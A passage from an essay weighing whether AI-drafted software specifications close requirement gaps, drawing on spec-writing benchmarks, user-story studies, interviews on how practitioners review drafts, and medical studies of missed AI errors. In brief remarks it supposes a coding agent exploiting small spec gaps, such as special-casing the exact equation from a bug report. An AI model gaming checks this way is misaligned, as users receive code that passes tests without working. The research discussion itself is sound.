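Gonzalez takes part of her argument from Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who objected in the late 1970s to proposals for machines that people could instruct in their native languages. Supporters hoped the machine would take over some of the human's work. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. He valued formal languages because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense. In ordinary language it is easy to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

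*Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* divides the work of using an interface into four parts: stating what one wants, interpreting the statement, verifying that the meaning survived, and resolving ambiguities. AI has made stating much easier and does most of the interpreting. The client still has to verify the result and resolve the ambiguities that depend on her wishes, and she may have more of both to do because the AI has produced more statements. Premise 1 wrongly assumes that stating is nearly all of the work.

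Dijkstra also suspected that machines of this kind would be as hard to build as to use, but that suspicion is now out of date. Syme (2025), in *On Natural Language Programming*, observes that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that people care about. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services who promotes Kiro, goes further in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, pointing out that almost all programs have always started from requirements in ordinary language. When a customer asked for a daily average, the programmer would ask whether she wanted the mean or the median. Language models make it possible to clarify requirements this way with a computer.

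Brooker thinks critics misjudge spec-driven development because they expect one step from a messy request to a perfect program, and count every further round as a failure. In his view, the rounds are how people get the program they want. This is a good reply to Dijkstra, but it also weakens premise 1. If the missing information comes out through questions, answers and corrections, then the labour of writing was not the reason it was missing.

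Some of what a spec leaves out may not belong in it. Syme (2025) argues in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* that what people call ambiguity is often useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less. Symphony's spec is detailed about waiting times, but it deliberately lets each implementer choose how closely a human must approve the agents' actions, and requires only that the implementer document the choice. Setting one approval rule for everyone would have closed that gap but made the spec worse for some users.

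### Why the cheapest spec stops short of completeness

The O'Reilly article that Stack Overflow republished starts from the total effort a piece of work takes. With almost no spec, building starts at once, but someone then has to review the output, explain what they meant, ask for changes and look for the next gap. A full formal spec takes a lot of work to write before building starts, but tests can then repeat the same check indefinitely. The article places the lowest total effort somewhere between these extremes for most work with agents.

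Let *x* be the level of detail in a spec, *W(x)* the work of producing and checking the spec at that level, and *R(x)* the work of correcting the software afterwards. As *x* increases, *W* rises and *R* falls. The total, *W(x)* + *R(x)*, is lowest where adding one more detail takes as much work as it saves, or *W′(x)* = −*R′(x)*. AI drafting reduces the work of adding each detail, so the best level of detail rises. It would rise to completeness only if the last few details took almost no work, but a person still has to decide whether each one is right.

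Stack Overflow's version charts these curves, and one chart shows agent-assisted specs with a lower minimum cost than human-written ones and a gentler rise beyond it. The curves illustrate the argument and do not come from measurements. The article identifies checking as the expensive step that people skip, and it warns that asking an agent to "write requirements" usually produces "polished fog". It adds that extra text can eventually increase the cost of corrections. Models become less reliable as their input grows, and an agent given old plans, current requirements and half-valid examples together may try to follow all of them.

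Where the minimum lies depends on the work. Moving data from one format to another is easy to constrain and test, so detailed specs soon save more effort than they take to write. Work that passes between several agents also needs detailed specs, because each agent treats the previous one's misunderstanding as fact. For exploratory work, such as a new product idea, the article recommends setting boundaries, stating what must and must not happen, and leaving the outcome open. This is a problem for the cheap-closure argument, because the incompleteness thesis applies most strongly to open-ended work, where additional criteria are also least worth having.

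### Clients who learn what they want by building

AI drafting is best at filling gaps in a spec where the client knows what they want but hasn't written it down, though it can fail even there. *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development* describes Brooker asking Kiro for a small browser version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings between three pegs. Kiro drafted the user stories, which Brooker could have changed before telling it to continue. When he played the finished game, he clicked a button labelled "Auto Solve", expecting it to solve the puzzle from his current position, but it started a new game instead.

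Brooker had the right behaviour in mind when he wrote the prompt. Adding two lines to the requirements file corrected the game, so the effort of writing them can hardly explain why they were missing. He had not noticed that they were needed until he clicked the button. Brooker presents the episode as a success for specs. This is partly fair, because the correction stayed in the file and later changes would not lose it.

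Breunig's own project shows the same thing on a seemingly simple task. He published whenwords, a software library that turns a computer's timestamp into a phrase such as "five hours ago". It contained no code, only a description of what the library should do and about 750 tests that he had generated. Users were to have their own agents write the code. More than a thousand people starred it, and some of them sent corrections, for example where a test's expected result broke the rounding rule in the description. Breunig had started with the idea that specs and tests go in and code comes out, but he came to think that "no spec is perfect" and that writing the code is one way to improve the spec.

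A sufficiently careful reader could have found those faults in advance. Agarwal and colleagues report a deeper difficulty from their interviews: people's intent kept developing as they built. Drafting a spec with an agent helped some of them see what they had not yet decided, but their intent was still not fully clear before implementation, and they kept refining specs as they worked. Some who began with only a vague idea built a prototype first, and one practitioner thought that people get better at knowing what they want with each thing they make. The interviewees were volunteers with a strong interest in the practice, so the study shows that this happens but not how often. Adam Tornhill makes the same point about programmers generally in *A Blast from the Past*. He writes that people solve problems by expressing an idea in code, testing it and observing what happens, and that each round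 improves their understanding of the problem.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues at OpenAI let Symphony handle routine tasks but work directly with an agent on problems that are ambiguous or require strong judgement. Unsupervised agents sometimes failed completely, and those failures revealed gaps that the team filled with better documentation and a clearer account of what good work looks like. The team also has agents explore vague ideas, at a cost it describes as near zero, and throws away the results it dislikes.

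Premise 1 is therefore true of some gaps and false of others. The effort of writing explains why many projects had no spec, and it probably explains why many specs omitted things that clients knew well. It does not explain why Brooker missed the Auto Solve rule, and it cannot explain why specs omitted preferences that nobody had yet formed. None of these sources measures how many gaps are of each kind, so they provide no evidence for the word "mainly" in the premise.

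AI drafting may also increase the number of decisions an owner has to get right. Shape of Code's *Specification based programming* (2026) predicts that as AI makes software cheaper to build, people will ask for programs that do more, and their specs will become large, complicated and badly organised, as code did. In the worked example, an owner who uses her savings to ask for twice as many features has 80 decisions to get right. If she again states a quarter of them, and the AI guesses the rest as accurately as before, she starts with 12 errors instead of 6.

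The argument can survive the loss of premise 1 if its supporters stop expecting one draft to close the gap, as Brooker has in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (2026). He calls software specifications "invariably incomplete" and says that projects extremely rarely know all their requirements at the start. He expects teams to revise the spec repeatedly as users react to the software, with AI making each round faster. In this version, the important time saving comes from building the software faster, because a client who can have a working page by the afternoon can discover by evening that she hates the order of the reviews. She still has to look at the page each time, and someone has to update the spec to reflect what she learns.

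## How complete and correct AI-drafted specifications are

Premise 2 of the cheap-closure argument is that AI drafts supply what a human author would leave out. The most exact evidence comes from benchmarks in which a model writes a spec as code and researchers run it against behaviour they already know to be right or wrong. Few of these benchmarks include human authors for comparison, and the specs are very unlike the prose that Kiro and Spec Kit produce. Some studies compare AI and human authors on user stories, but they are smaller and mostly use old models.

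### Running drafts against right and wrong behaviour

In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write specs as short Python functions. Each spec has a precondition, which checks whether the input is legal, and a postcondition, which checks the output. To pass, a spec must be sound, meaning it accepts every valid test case, and complete, meaning it rejects every invalid one.

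The benchmark has 2,494 self-contained problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with about 218 test cases for each. LeetCode's judging system supplied the right answers. The wrong answers came from models' failed attempts at the same problems, so they are mistakes a coding agent might make.

Another 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the report and the relevant code, then writes conditions for the functions the repair will change. Chen and colleagues attach these conditions to the functions and run the project's tests. A spec is sound if it accepts everything the repaired project does in those tests, and complete if it rejects what the unrepaired project does in the tests that expose the bug (about three per task).

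| Model | Functions: sound | Functions: complete | Functions: both | Repositories: sound | Repositories: complete | Repositories: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |

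The AI-drafted specifications for single functions were too loose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications nearly always accepted correct work, but almost half of them also accepted something incorrect. GPT-5-mini had the highest pass rate of any model, at 47.0%.

The gaps in incomplete specs were usually small. Gemini's specs rejected 94.3% of invalid cases when scored test by test, which implies that its incomplete specs rejected roughly 88%. A random mistake would therefore have about a one in eight chance of passing an incomplete spec. But an agent that optimizes for the stated criteria does not make mistakes at random, so it may exploit even a small gap.

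For the two models whose errors the researchers classified, about half of the failed test cases involved the type or range of the data, such as a wrong upper limit on the numbers in a list. LeetCode problems depend on such limits, but the owner of a craft shop would rarely care about them.

On repositories, the drafts were more often too strict or broken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best pass rate, 20.2%. A spec that rejects everything counts as complete, so completeness scores can look good even when the specs are unusable. They were higher than the soundness scores, and GPT-5 had the highest, 58.6%, but passed only 8.6% of the tasks.

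Chen and colleagues also compare writing specs with writing code, and find that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 77.2% of the SWE-bench tasks but writes a passing spec for only 21.0% of them. They conclude that a model can solve a task without being able to state precisely what a solution must do.

The gap is real, but it probably exaggerates the weakness of AI-drafted specifications. Anthropic reported the 77.2% itself, using its own set-up. About two-thirds of Claude's failures on the repository specs were technical: the spec used something it had not imported, called a function with the wrong arguments, or never ran. A criterion written in plain English cannot fail because of a missing import. The remaining third would have rejected good work. One required two inputs to have the same length, which fails for sparse matrices (a way of storing tables that are mostly zeros) because their length is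 not defined.

One of the benchmark's sample specs covers a bug in SymPy, an algebra library, which stopped with an error on a certain equation when it should have returned a description of the solutions. The AI-written spec requires the right kind of answer for that exact equation but still accepts the old error for every other equation. A coding agent could meet the spec by adding a special case for the equation in the bug report, which wouldn't help a user with a slightly different equation. This problem would matter just as much in a spec written in prose.

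### Newer models, and a human baseline

All 15 models in that benchmark date from 2025, and much stronger ones have followed. The best later result comes from *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 1,006 competition problems, with specs in a formal language for Rust programs. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and an adequate spec for 57.16%. The tasks and scoring differ too much to compare these figures directly with the older results, but the gap between coding and specifying has persisted through at least one generation of models.

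Xie and colleagues found a similar problem in their own reference specs, most of which a coding agent drafted and human experts then reviewed. When they tested the specs against deliberately wrong outputs, they found 60 that were incomplete. One of these accepted −9 and −8 as the output of a function that should return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent.

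Code from working projects is harder to specify than competition problems. In *PostcondBench*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) took 420 functions from 121 open-source projects and made about two dozen faulty versions of each. A model's postconditions had to accept the original function and reject every faulty version. GPT-5's did this for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the five models, fewer than half of the postconditions that accepted the original also rejected all the faulty versions.

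None of these results directly tests premise 2, which compares AI drafts with what a person would have written. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include a human baseline. Specialists spent several person-weeks writing formal specs for 164 small programming problems, and six models wrote specs for the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove, example by example, that each spec accepted the right outputs. It succeeded for 50 of the human specs and 46 of its own.

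GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored much lower, at 25 and 24. But the human score is a reason to be cautious about every low score in this kind of test. The specialists had carefully reviewed one another's specs, and more than two-thirds still failed, apparently mostly because the proofs were too hard for the model. Yang and colleagues stress that a failed proof may reflect a bad spec or a weak prover. They also found that the models' specs rarely got a program's purpose wrong. Mistakes in the formal language were more common, and 22% of Gemini's specs were not valid in it.

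The near-tie is also limited evidence, because the models saw a working program along with each description and could read the intended behaviour from it. Most of the other benchmarks likewise start from a full problem statement or a detailed bug report. They measure how well a model turns stated intent into an exact specification. That skill is useful, but a client's one-line request leaves most of the intent unstated.

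### User stories from models and from people

In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues tested language models that did have to learn what the customer wanted through conversation. They repeated an experiment in which 30 students each interviewed a customer twice about software for running a summer camp, then wrote 50 to 60 user stories. A researcher played the customer and answered from a list of 53 stories that the students never saw. In the new version, ten language models replaced the students, with 30 runs each, and another copy of the model played the customer.

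The models' stories covered between 58% and 96% of the 53 reference stories, depending on the model, while the students' stories covered 53%. Of these studies' results, this comes closest to measuring *s*, the share of open decisions that a draft states, and it favours the models. However, the AI customer was given the reference stories and may have passed on their wording more faithfully than a person would. Similar wording raises the score, because a program counts two stories as the same when their text is close enough.

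Wording also affects a second result, how much the lists differed from one another. On average, 98.6% of one student's stories had no match in another student's list, compared with 44% to 75% for two runs of the same model. Much of that 98.6% must be phrasing, because the students had all interviewed the same customer and can't have disagreed about nearly everything. Even so, asking the same model for a second draft may not reveal omissions, because it will tend to return many of the same stories and may well leave out the same things.

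The people wrote better stories than the models. Claude 3 Opus, whose marks closely matched those of human judges in a trial, marked each story on five criteria and rejected any that failed at least one. It rejected 9.4% of the reference stories, 14.6% of the students' stories, and between 16.6% and 77.3% of the models' stories, depending on the model. The 16.6% was for Claude 3 Opus's own stories.

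Many of the models were weakest at explaining why the user wanted a feature. On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4 scored 1.54 for this and the students 2.68. Leaving out the reason can do harm later, because a coding agent has less basis for choosing defaults if the specification asks for reviews without saying that they are meant to help shoppers trust the shop. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well explain the reasons better.

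*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study at the IT consultancy Fincons. The researchers gave three models the slides and meeting minutes that the company's analysts had used to specify part of a digital rights system, and compared the models' user stories with the analysts' 19. The rejection rate was 15.8% for the analysts' stories and 20% to 29% for the models'. However, the analysts had three of 19 stories rejected and GPT-4o had four of 20, a difference of one story, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

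At least three of the analysts' stories were missing from all three models' drafts. The analysts knew the information behind these stories but had never written it down, so it was not in the slides or the minutes.

*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) argues that any language model is likely to be poor at supplying needs that people never write down. Models answer questions less accurately when their training data contains few documents on the subject, and unwritten needs are rare in that data almost by definition. The paper does not measure this effect. Better models should make fewer errors in formal notation, as the newer results already suggest, but they will still lack whatever the client has never said or written down.

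### Length and coverage

People may mistake a long draft for a thorough one. When Böckeler tried the tools in September 2025, for example, she gave Kiro a small bug to fix, and in its user story about new category formats, a developer wants a function to "handle edge cases gracefully".

That sentence doesn't name an edge case or define a graceful response. No particular result fails it, so it doesn't shrink S, the set of results that meet the spec. A criterion that products with no category must appear under "Other" would be shorter and exclude some results.

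In her test, Spec Kit produced eight repetitive files for a single spec. She wanted a pop-up window that summarised data from an existing dashboard, but she never finished building it. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running the tool and reviewing its documents, and felt more in control. This is one engineer's experience with early versions of both products, and neither task was the kind of new application that the tutorials favour.

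Tests show a similar pattern. Across 52 tasks, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that AI-written tests averaged 31.0 lines and human-written tests 9.6. The AI tests exercised 88.5% of the lines of code and the human tests 84.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The longer AI tests scored higher on edge cases and on finding faults, but the human tests found more faults per line.

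*From What to How* (2026) similarly reports that models writing acceptance tests from written requirements can match the code coverage that people achieve. But code coverage is the share of a program that runs during testing, so it cannot detect a feature that nobody built. If the craft shop's review page has no check for verified buyers, tests can run every line of it and still miss the problem.

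### What an AI added to a banking spec, and what it dropped

The strongest evidence for AI drafting in this literature is a small example. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) of IBM Research describes using ChatGPT to develop a spec for transfers between online bank accounts. Farchi wrote the core of it in English with some mathematics. The central requirement was that transfers never change the total amount of money in all the accounts. This is an invariant, a statement that must stay true whatever the system does.

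ChatGPT then contributed correct lower-level invariants that Farchi had not stated. While proving the main invariant, it pointed out that "amount of money" needed a definition, and they settled on the sum of the balances. Farchi also asked what a test run would have to include to count as exercising the invariant. ChatGPT listed five conditions, including that some transfers succeed and others fail for lack of funds, and that several transfers happen in the same step. Farchi reviewed the list and found it adequate. A human author in a hurry could easily have left out any of this, as premise 2 predicts.

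In the same study, however, ChatGPT sometimes dropped whole tasks or sections without mentioning it once a spec grew beyond a few pages. When it translated the transfer rules into Z, a formal notation, it also left out Farchi's written condition that the paying account must belong to the customer named as the payer, so the translated rules would have let one customer spend another's money.

The proof was valid, but it did not reveal the omission in the spec that permitted theft. A transfer of amount *f* takes *f* from one balance and adds *f* to another, so the total changes by −*f* + *f* = 0 and the invariant holds whoever owns the accounts. Farchi found the omission by reading the rules.

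Farchi calls these observations anecdotal. One person wrote the spec and judged the results, there was no comparison group, and the model was from early 2026. The study can't show how often an AI adds a useful requirement or drops a necessary one, but it shows that both can happen in one short project, and that a person can lose a requirement she has already stated.

### Which gaps a draft can fill

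AI drafts should do best where a spec has no rule for a case, because a model can find such cases by going through the possible inputs, as ChatGPT did with failed transfers. But models don't find them consistently. Siddeeq, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin*, had GPT-4o-mini write acceptance criteria for 107 existing requirements from four software projects. Their detailed prompt required at least one failure or edge case for every feature, but by a keyword count only 67% of the features had one. A plain two-sentence prompt reached 81%, apparently because it produced fewer and larger features. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and a keyword count will miss some cases, but users can't assume that a draft covers failures just because they asked for them.

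Both prompts covered more than 90% of the requirements. This suggests that a model can carry over most of what it receives, but the figure doesn't account for requirements missing from the original documents.

An AI draft usually replaces an ambiguous phrase with one definite reading. This closes the gap if the reading is right but makes the spec unsound if it is wrong, as happened with GPT-4's spec for the duplicates problem. AI drafts are also not obviously clearer than human ones. *From Reviews to Requirements* (Sakib, Akhand and colleagues, 2026) compared user stories that models and two experienced practitioners wrote from app reviews. An automatic classifier scored the models' stories higher than the practitioners' for brevity and focus (0.94 against 0.83), but only slightly higher for lack of ambiguity (0.57 to 0.60 against 0.56). The models' stories also overlapped with one another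 slightly more than the practitioners' did.

An AI draft can fill gaps in a client's criteria with what most clients in her position would want, such as an error message for an invalid form, and she may welcome the additions. But evidence from Fincons suggests that it will miss what only she or her staff know, which fits the pattern Arbel and Hoffman found in contracts. The model may also fill those gaps with plausible details. Breaux and Singhal note that scenarios generated from user stories can include assumptions that the stories don't contain, for example about what data the system holds.

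A model has some advantage over a single author in covering circumstances that nobody foresaw, because it was trained on text about many more products than she has read about. It might well suggest a rule for recalled mugs, but none of these studies tests how well models cover such circumstances.

No draft can capture preferences the client has not yet formed. If she has not decided how to order the reviews on a page, the draft will probably still specify an order, perhaps newest first, because the page needs one. That choice will appear in the same format as the decisions she did make, worded just as firmly.

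## How closely people read the drafts they approve

When an AI draft puts the newest reviews first, the owner of the craft shop has to notice that she never chose that order. Premise 3 of the cheap-closure argument is that people can check a draft with less work than writing one, and that they do check it. The dispute depends on this premise, because unless drafting improves the AI's guesses, a draft that nobody corrects leaves as many errors as no draft. Studies of software developers give a fair idea of how much people read, but the best measurements of how much they notice come from medicine.

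### What practitioners say they read

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, for a median of 55 minutes each. They also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments about spec-driven development, and examined 36,890 specs from the 266 active public repositories that passed their filter.

Eight of the interviewees had built and released a tool for spec-driven development. The other 13 used other people's tools or their own workflows. The two groups reviewed specs differently. The tool makers' accounts largely match what the tools' documentation recommends, so where the groups differ, the other interviewees have probably departed from the recommendations.

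| How the participant reviewed specs | Tool users (13) | Tool makers (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 3 | 4 |
| Read parts or skimmed | 6 | 1 |
| Left the review mainly to other agents | 4 | 1 |
| Practice not recorded | 0 | 2 |

Ten of the 13 tool users did not usually read the whole spec. Those who delegated the reading to AI asked a second model to criticize the draft, prompted a model to look for gaps, or asked whether the draft dealt with their concerns. Seven participants approved each phase of a tool's workflow, sometimes after only skimming the document, so a record of their approvals would not show how carefully they had read it.

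The burden of reading specs probably comes from the number of documents more than the length of each one. One tool user did complain that long agent-written specs were hard to read, but the typical spec takes only a few minutes. In the repositories, the median Spec Kit spec has 1,286 words and the median Kiro requirements document has 877. The median repository holds 19 specs, even without OpenSpec's records of individual changes, and most of the tools also produce plans and task lists.

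Much of the text is also about how to build the software. An AI classifier found implementation detail in 77.6% of the specs, and three-quarters of those specs named things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions. The craft shop's owner would have to look through such details to find the sentence about who may post a review.

The interviewees were volunteers, so the table cannot show how common each habit is. People who volunteer an hour to talk about specs probably read them more carefully than average.

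### What the repositories record

Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person has ever changed a spec.

Agarwal and colleagues also counted inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of a proposed change. They found 1,731 on specs, and bots wrote 68.5% of them. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies in existing discussions. Only 112 human comments started a discussion, and these came from 31 repositories. In 210 of the 266 repositories, nobody left an inline comment on a spec.

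These figures are weaker evidence about reading than they seem. Inline comments appear only when a developer submits the spec as a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before it joins the project, and some developers skip that step. Agarwal and colleagues caution that review may happen without being recorded in the repository. A team may go through a spec in a meeting, and a sole author can read every line without leaving a record.

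The histories also leave out anything that happened before a file was moved. OpenSpec, which accounts for 78.4% of the files, moves every completed change into an archive, so earlier contributors can be missing. The repositories show that a second human reader rarely changes a spec, but not how carefully the first one read it.

### Reading the plan instead of the code

Some developers read an agent's plan and then rely on it heavily. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Many put real effort into planning with the agent. One would ask it why the program needed two classes, and another wrote the central piece of code himself when the plan kept getting the main idea wrong.

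Once they had a plan they liked, several treated it as an accurate account of the agent's work. They judged the finished job largely by the plan, which was much easier to read than the code. "I just look at the plan," one said, "and then if I don't like something, I mention it." Another had adopted spec-driven development because critiquing every step did not scale. He wanted task lists that a model could "blindly follow".

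This is more favorable to premise 3 than the table of reading habits, since these developers at least engaged with the plan. But if they read the plan instead of the code, they won't have a chance to catch in the code any errors they missed in the plan. They are also assuming that the agent follows the plan, which is premise 4.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers tended to trust the agent when they met something unfamiliar. One said that when he didn't know a software library, he usually had to accept the model's answers about it. This matters for specs because a reader can object only to what she understands. The craft shop's owner can judge a criterion about verified buyers, but she may have no opinion on a database table, even if its design makes it impossible to record who bought what.

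A survey of 203 developers suggests that those who review an agent's code carefully do not reliably take the same care with its requests for permission to act. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked them about requests such as those to run a command or read a file. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents were most careful about requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% often approved even those without close review.

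People may well take more care over specs than over permission requests, because a permission request interrupts a task, while a spec is a document the user asked for. The survey also relied on developers' own reports, and Wu and colleagues did not design its sample to be representative. Its answers on code review are more relevant to how people read specs. Of the respondents, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

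In the same survey, 63% said they compared an agent's output with the requirements. That is a sensible check on the agent, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the requirements.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Someone can read every word of a draft and still miss its errors. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires drafts with known ones, and the clearest experiment of this kind used medical messages, a very different field from software. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies.

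The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to the summary in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one of the 20 physicians dealt with all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so 25% to 35% caught it. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

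In the craft shop example, a catch rate of one-third would remove 1.6 of the 4.8 wrong statements in the draft. The remaining 3.2, plus the 1.2 wrong defaults that nobody wrote down, would leave 4.4 of the original 6 errors. The error rates were also similar, as 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty and the example assumed that 20% of the AI's statements were wrong. But one-third is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate for specs. The rate could be higher, because the owner of a craft shop knows her own wishes better than a physician knows a patient's history, and she has no queue of other messages to answer. It could also be lower, because physicians have years of training in the subject of the drafts, and a reply to a patient is usually much shorter than a spec.

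Other medical studies show that the catch rate can vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. All three groups were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right.

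Expertise helped, but the best group was still wrong on more than half of the images with bad suggestions. The study began with a run of correct suggestions, and the same could happen in software. A user whose first few specs from Kiro turn out well has good reason to trust the next one, and may check it less.

Human review has done much better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference may be partly due to the kind of error. A misheard word often turns its sentence into nonsense, which readers notice at once, but a language model's mistakes are harder to spot because they usually come in sentences that make sense.

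Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified about 70% of what AI drafted for them. They may have skimmed the safe passages to concentrate on the risky ones, or they may have grown complacent; the survey could not establish which. Clinicians who had encountered errors before verified more, while greater trust in the tools was associated with less verification.

Knowing about the risks did not make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. People may become more cautious after finding an error in their own work than after hearing about one in someone else's.

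### Why a missing requirement is hard to see

Even experts who judge specs for a living can pass one with a large hole in it. A research team had GPT-4 write specs for simple programming tasks in Dafny, a language in which a computer can prove that a program meets its spec. The team then reviewed each spec by hand and labelled it wrong, weak or strong. One task was to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4's spec had two conditions:

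1. Every number in the result appears in both lists.
2. No number appears in the result twice.

The reviewers labelled this spec strong. It is sound, because every correct answer meets both conditions. But Lahiri points out that an empty list also meets them. It contains no numbers that could be missing from either input or occur twice, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

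Lahiri found the fault by altering correct outputs. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right answer is 4 and 5, but the spec also accepted 4 alone and 5 alone. It scored 0.6 for completeness. The first condition required a number to appear in both lists *if* it was in the result, when it should have used *if and only if*. In Dafny's notation, the repair only meant replacing a one-way arrow with a two-way arrow.

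At least two more of the 64 specs Lahiri checked were labeled "strong" but had a similar fault. One was for a function that removes the elements of one list from another. It barred unwanted numbers from the result but did not require the wanted ones, so the empty list passed again. The other was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the answer, so an answer of one million would pass for most lists.

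Most of the reviewers' labels agreed with the automatic scores, so the experts weren't careless. Every statement in the three specs is true, but each spec is missing a statement it needs. GPT-4's condition for the duplicates problem had the same weakness.

A reader checks a sentence in a draft by comparing it with what she wants. When the draft omits a requirement, she has no sentence to compare, so she has to think of the requirement herself and then notice that it is missing. That is much the same work as writing the requirement. Checking a draft may therefore take far less effort than writing one when the draft contains a wrong statement, but hardly less when it leaves something out. The argument that AI drafts can close gaps with little effort requires a saving in both cases.

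Good prose makes gaps in a draft harder to notice. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that requirements from a language model can look plausible while being incomplete or ambiguous, and recommends templates that make triggers, exceptions and measurable criteria explicit. A template helps a human author because an empty box under "exceptions" is a visible gap, but it helps the reader of an AI draft less because a model can put something in every box.

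Partial mentions can also hide a gap. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes to see whether AI reviewers would notice, and the reviewers mostly did little better than chance. In real notes, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a second mention under another heading, even their improved methods failed. The study tested AI reviewers, but a spec could mislead a person in the same way. Suppose the introduction to the craft shop's spec mentions "trusted reviews from real customers" but no criterion restricts who can post. A reader could easily think the spec had covered this.

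Evidence is mixed on whether people are especially bad at noticing omissions. *For the record* concludes from several simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, but Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's experiment with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The patient's message may have helped, because a physician who has just read three questions can see that the reply answers only two. The owner of the craft shop has no such list to check against unless she writes one.

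Software researchers studied this problem long before AI drafting, through experiments on inspections, in which several people search a requirements document for faults and then meet to pool their findings. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students inspect documents in teams of three. Some students searched however they liked, some used a general checklist, and others followed a set procedure for one class of fault, such as ambiguous or missing functions. The students with a specific procedure found more faults than the others, and those with the checklist did no better than those with no method. The meetings brought no net gain, because the teams forgot or dropped about as many faults as they discovered there.

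The participants were students reviewing human-written documents, so the exact results may not carry over to AI drafts. Still, the findings suggest that giving reviewers something specific to look for helps much more than telling them to be thorough.

More recent work shows how much careful human review can miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a set of 300 reference problems that went through both human review and machine proof. Fourteen had errors in their specifications, and both methods found the error in only three. Overall, confirmed errors were more common in the easy problems (9.7%) than in the hard ones (5.5%). The hard problems may have had fewer errors, or their errors may have been harder to find.

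### Teams that read everything

Defenders of premise 3 can point to the seven practitioners, of the 21 whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, who reviewed every spec in full. These seven typically worked in organisations where reviewing specs was a shared activity. In one, requirements engineers and stakeholders read the specs, another divided each spec among several reviewers, and a third required a technical lead's approval. One tool maker said that whole teams of users circulated a spec for comment as they would any formal proposal.

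Agarwal and colleagues think that this setting may matter as much as whether someone makes tools or uses them. If so, shallow reading depends more on how people organise the work than on AI drafting itself. A company whose product managers and senior engineers already read requirements can have them read AI drafts instead. A developer working alone has nobody else to read the draft, and most of the specs in the public repositories seem to come from developers working alone.

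Reading a spec in full takes time, but some tool makers found a concise spec less tiring to review than the code it replaced. This supports the claim that checking can take little effort, provided the spec stays concise.

### Reading as a way of deciding

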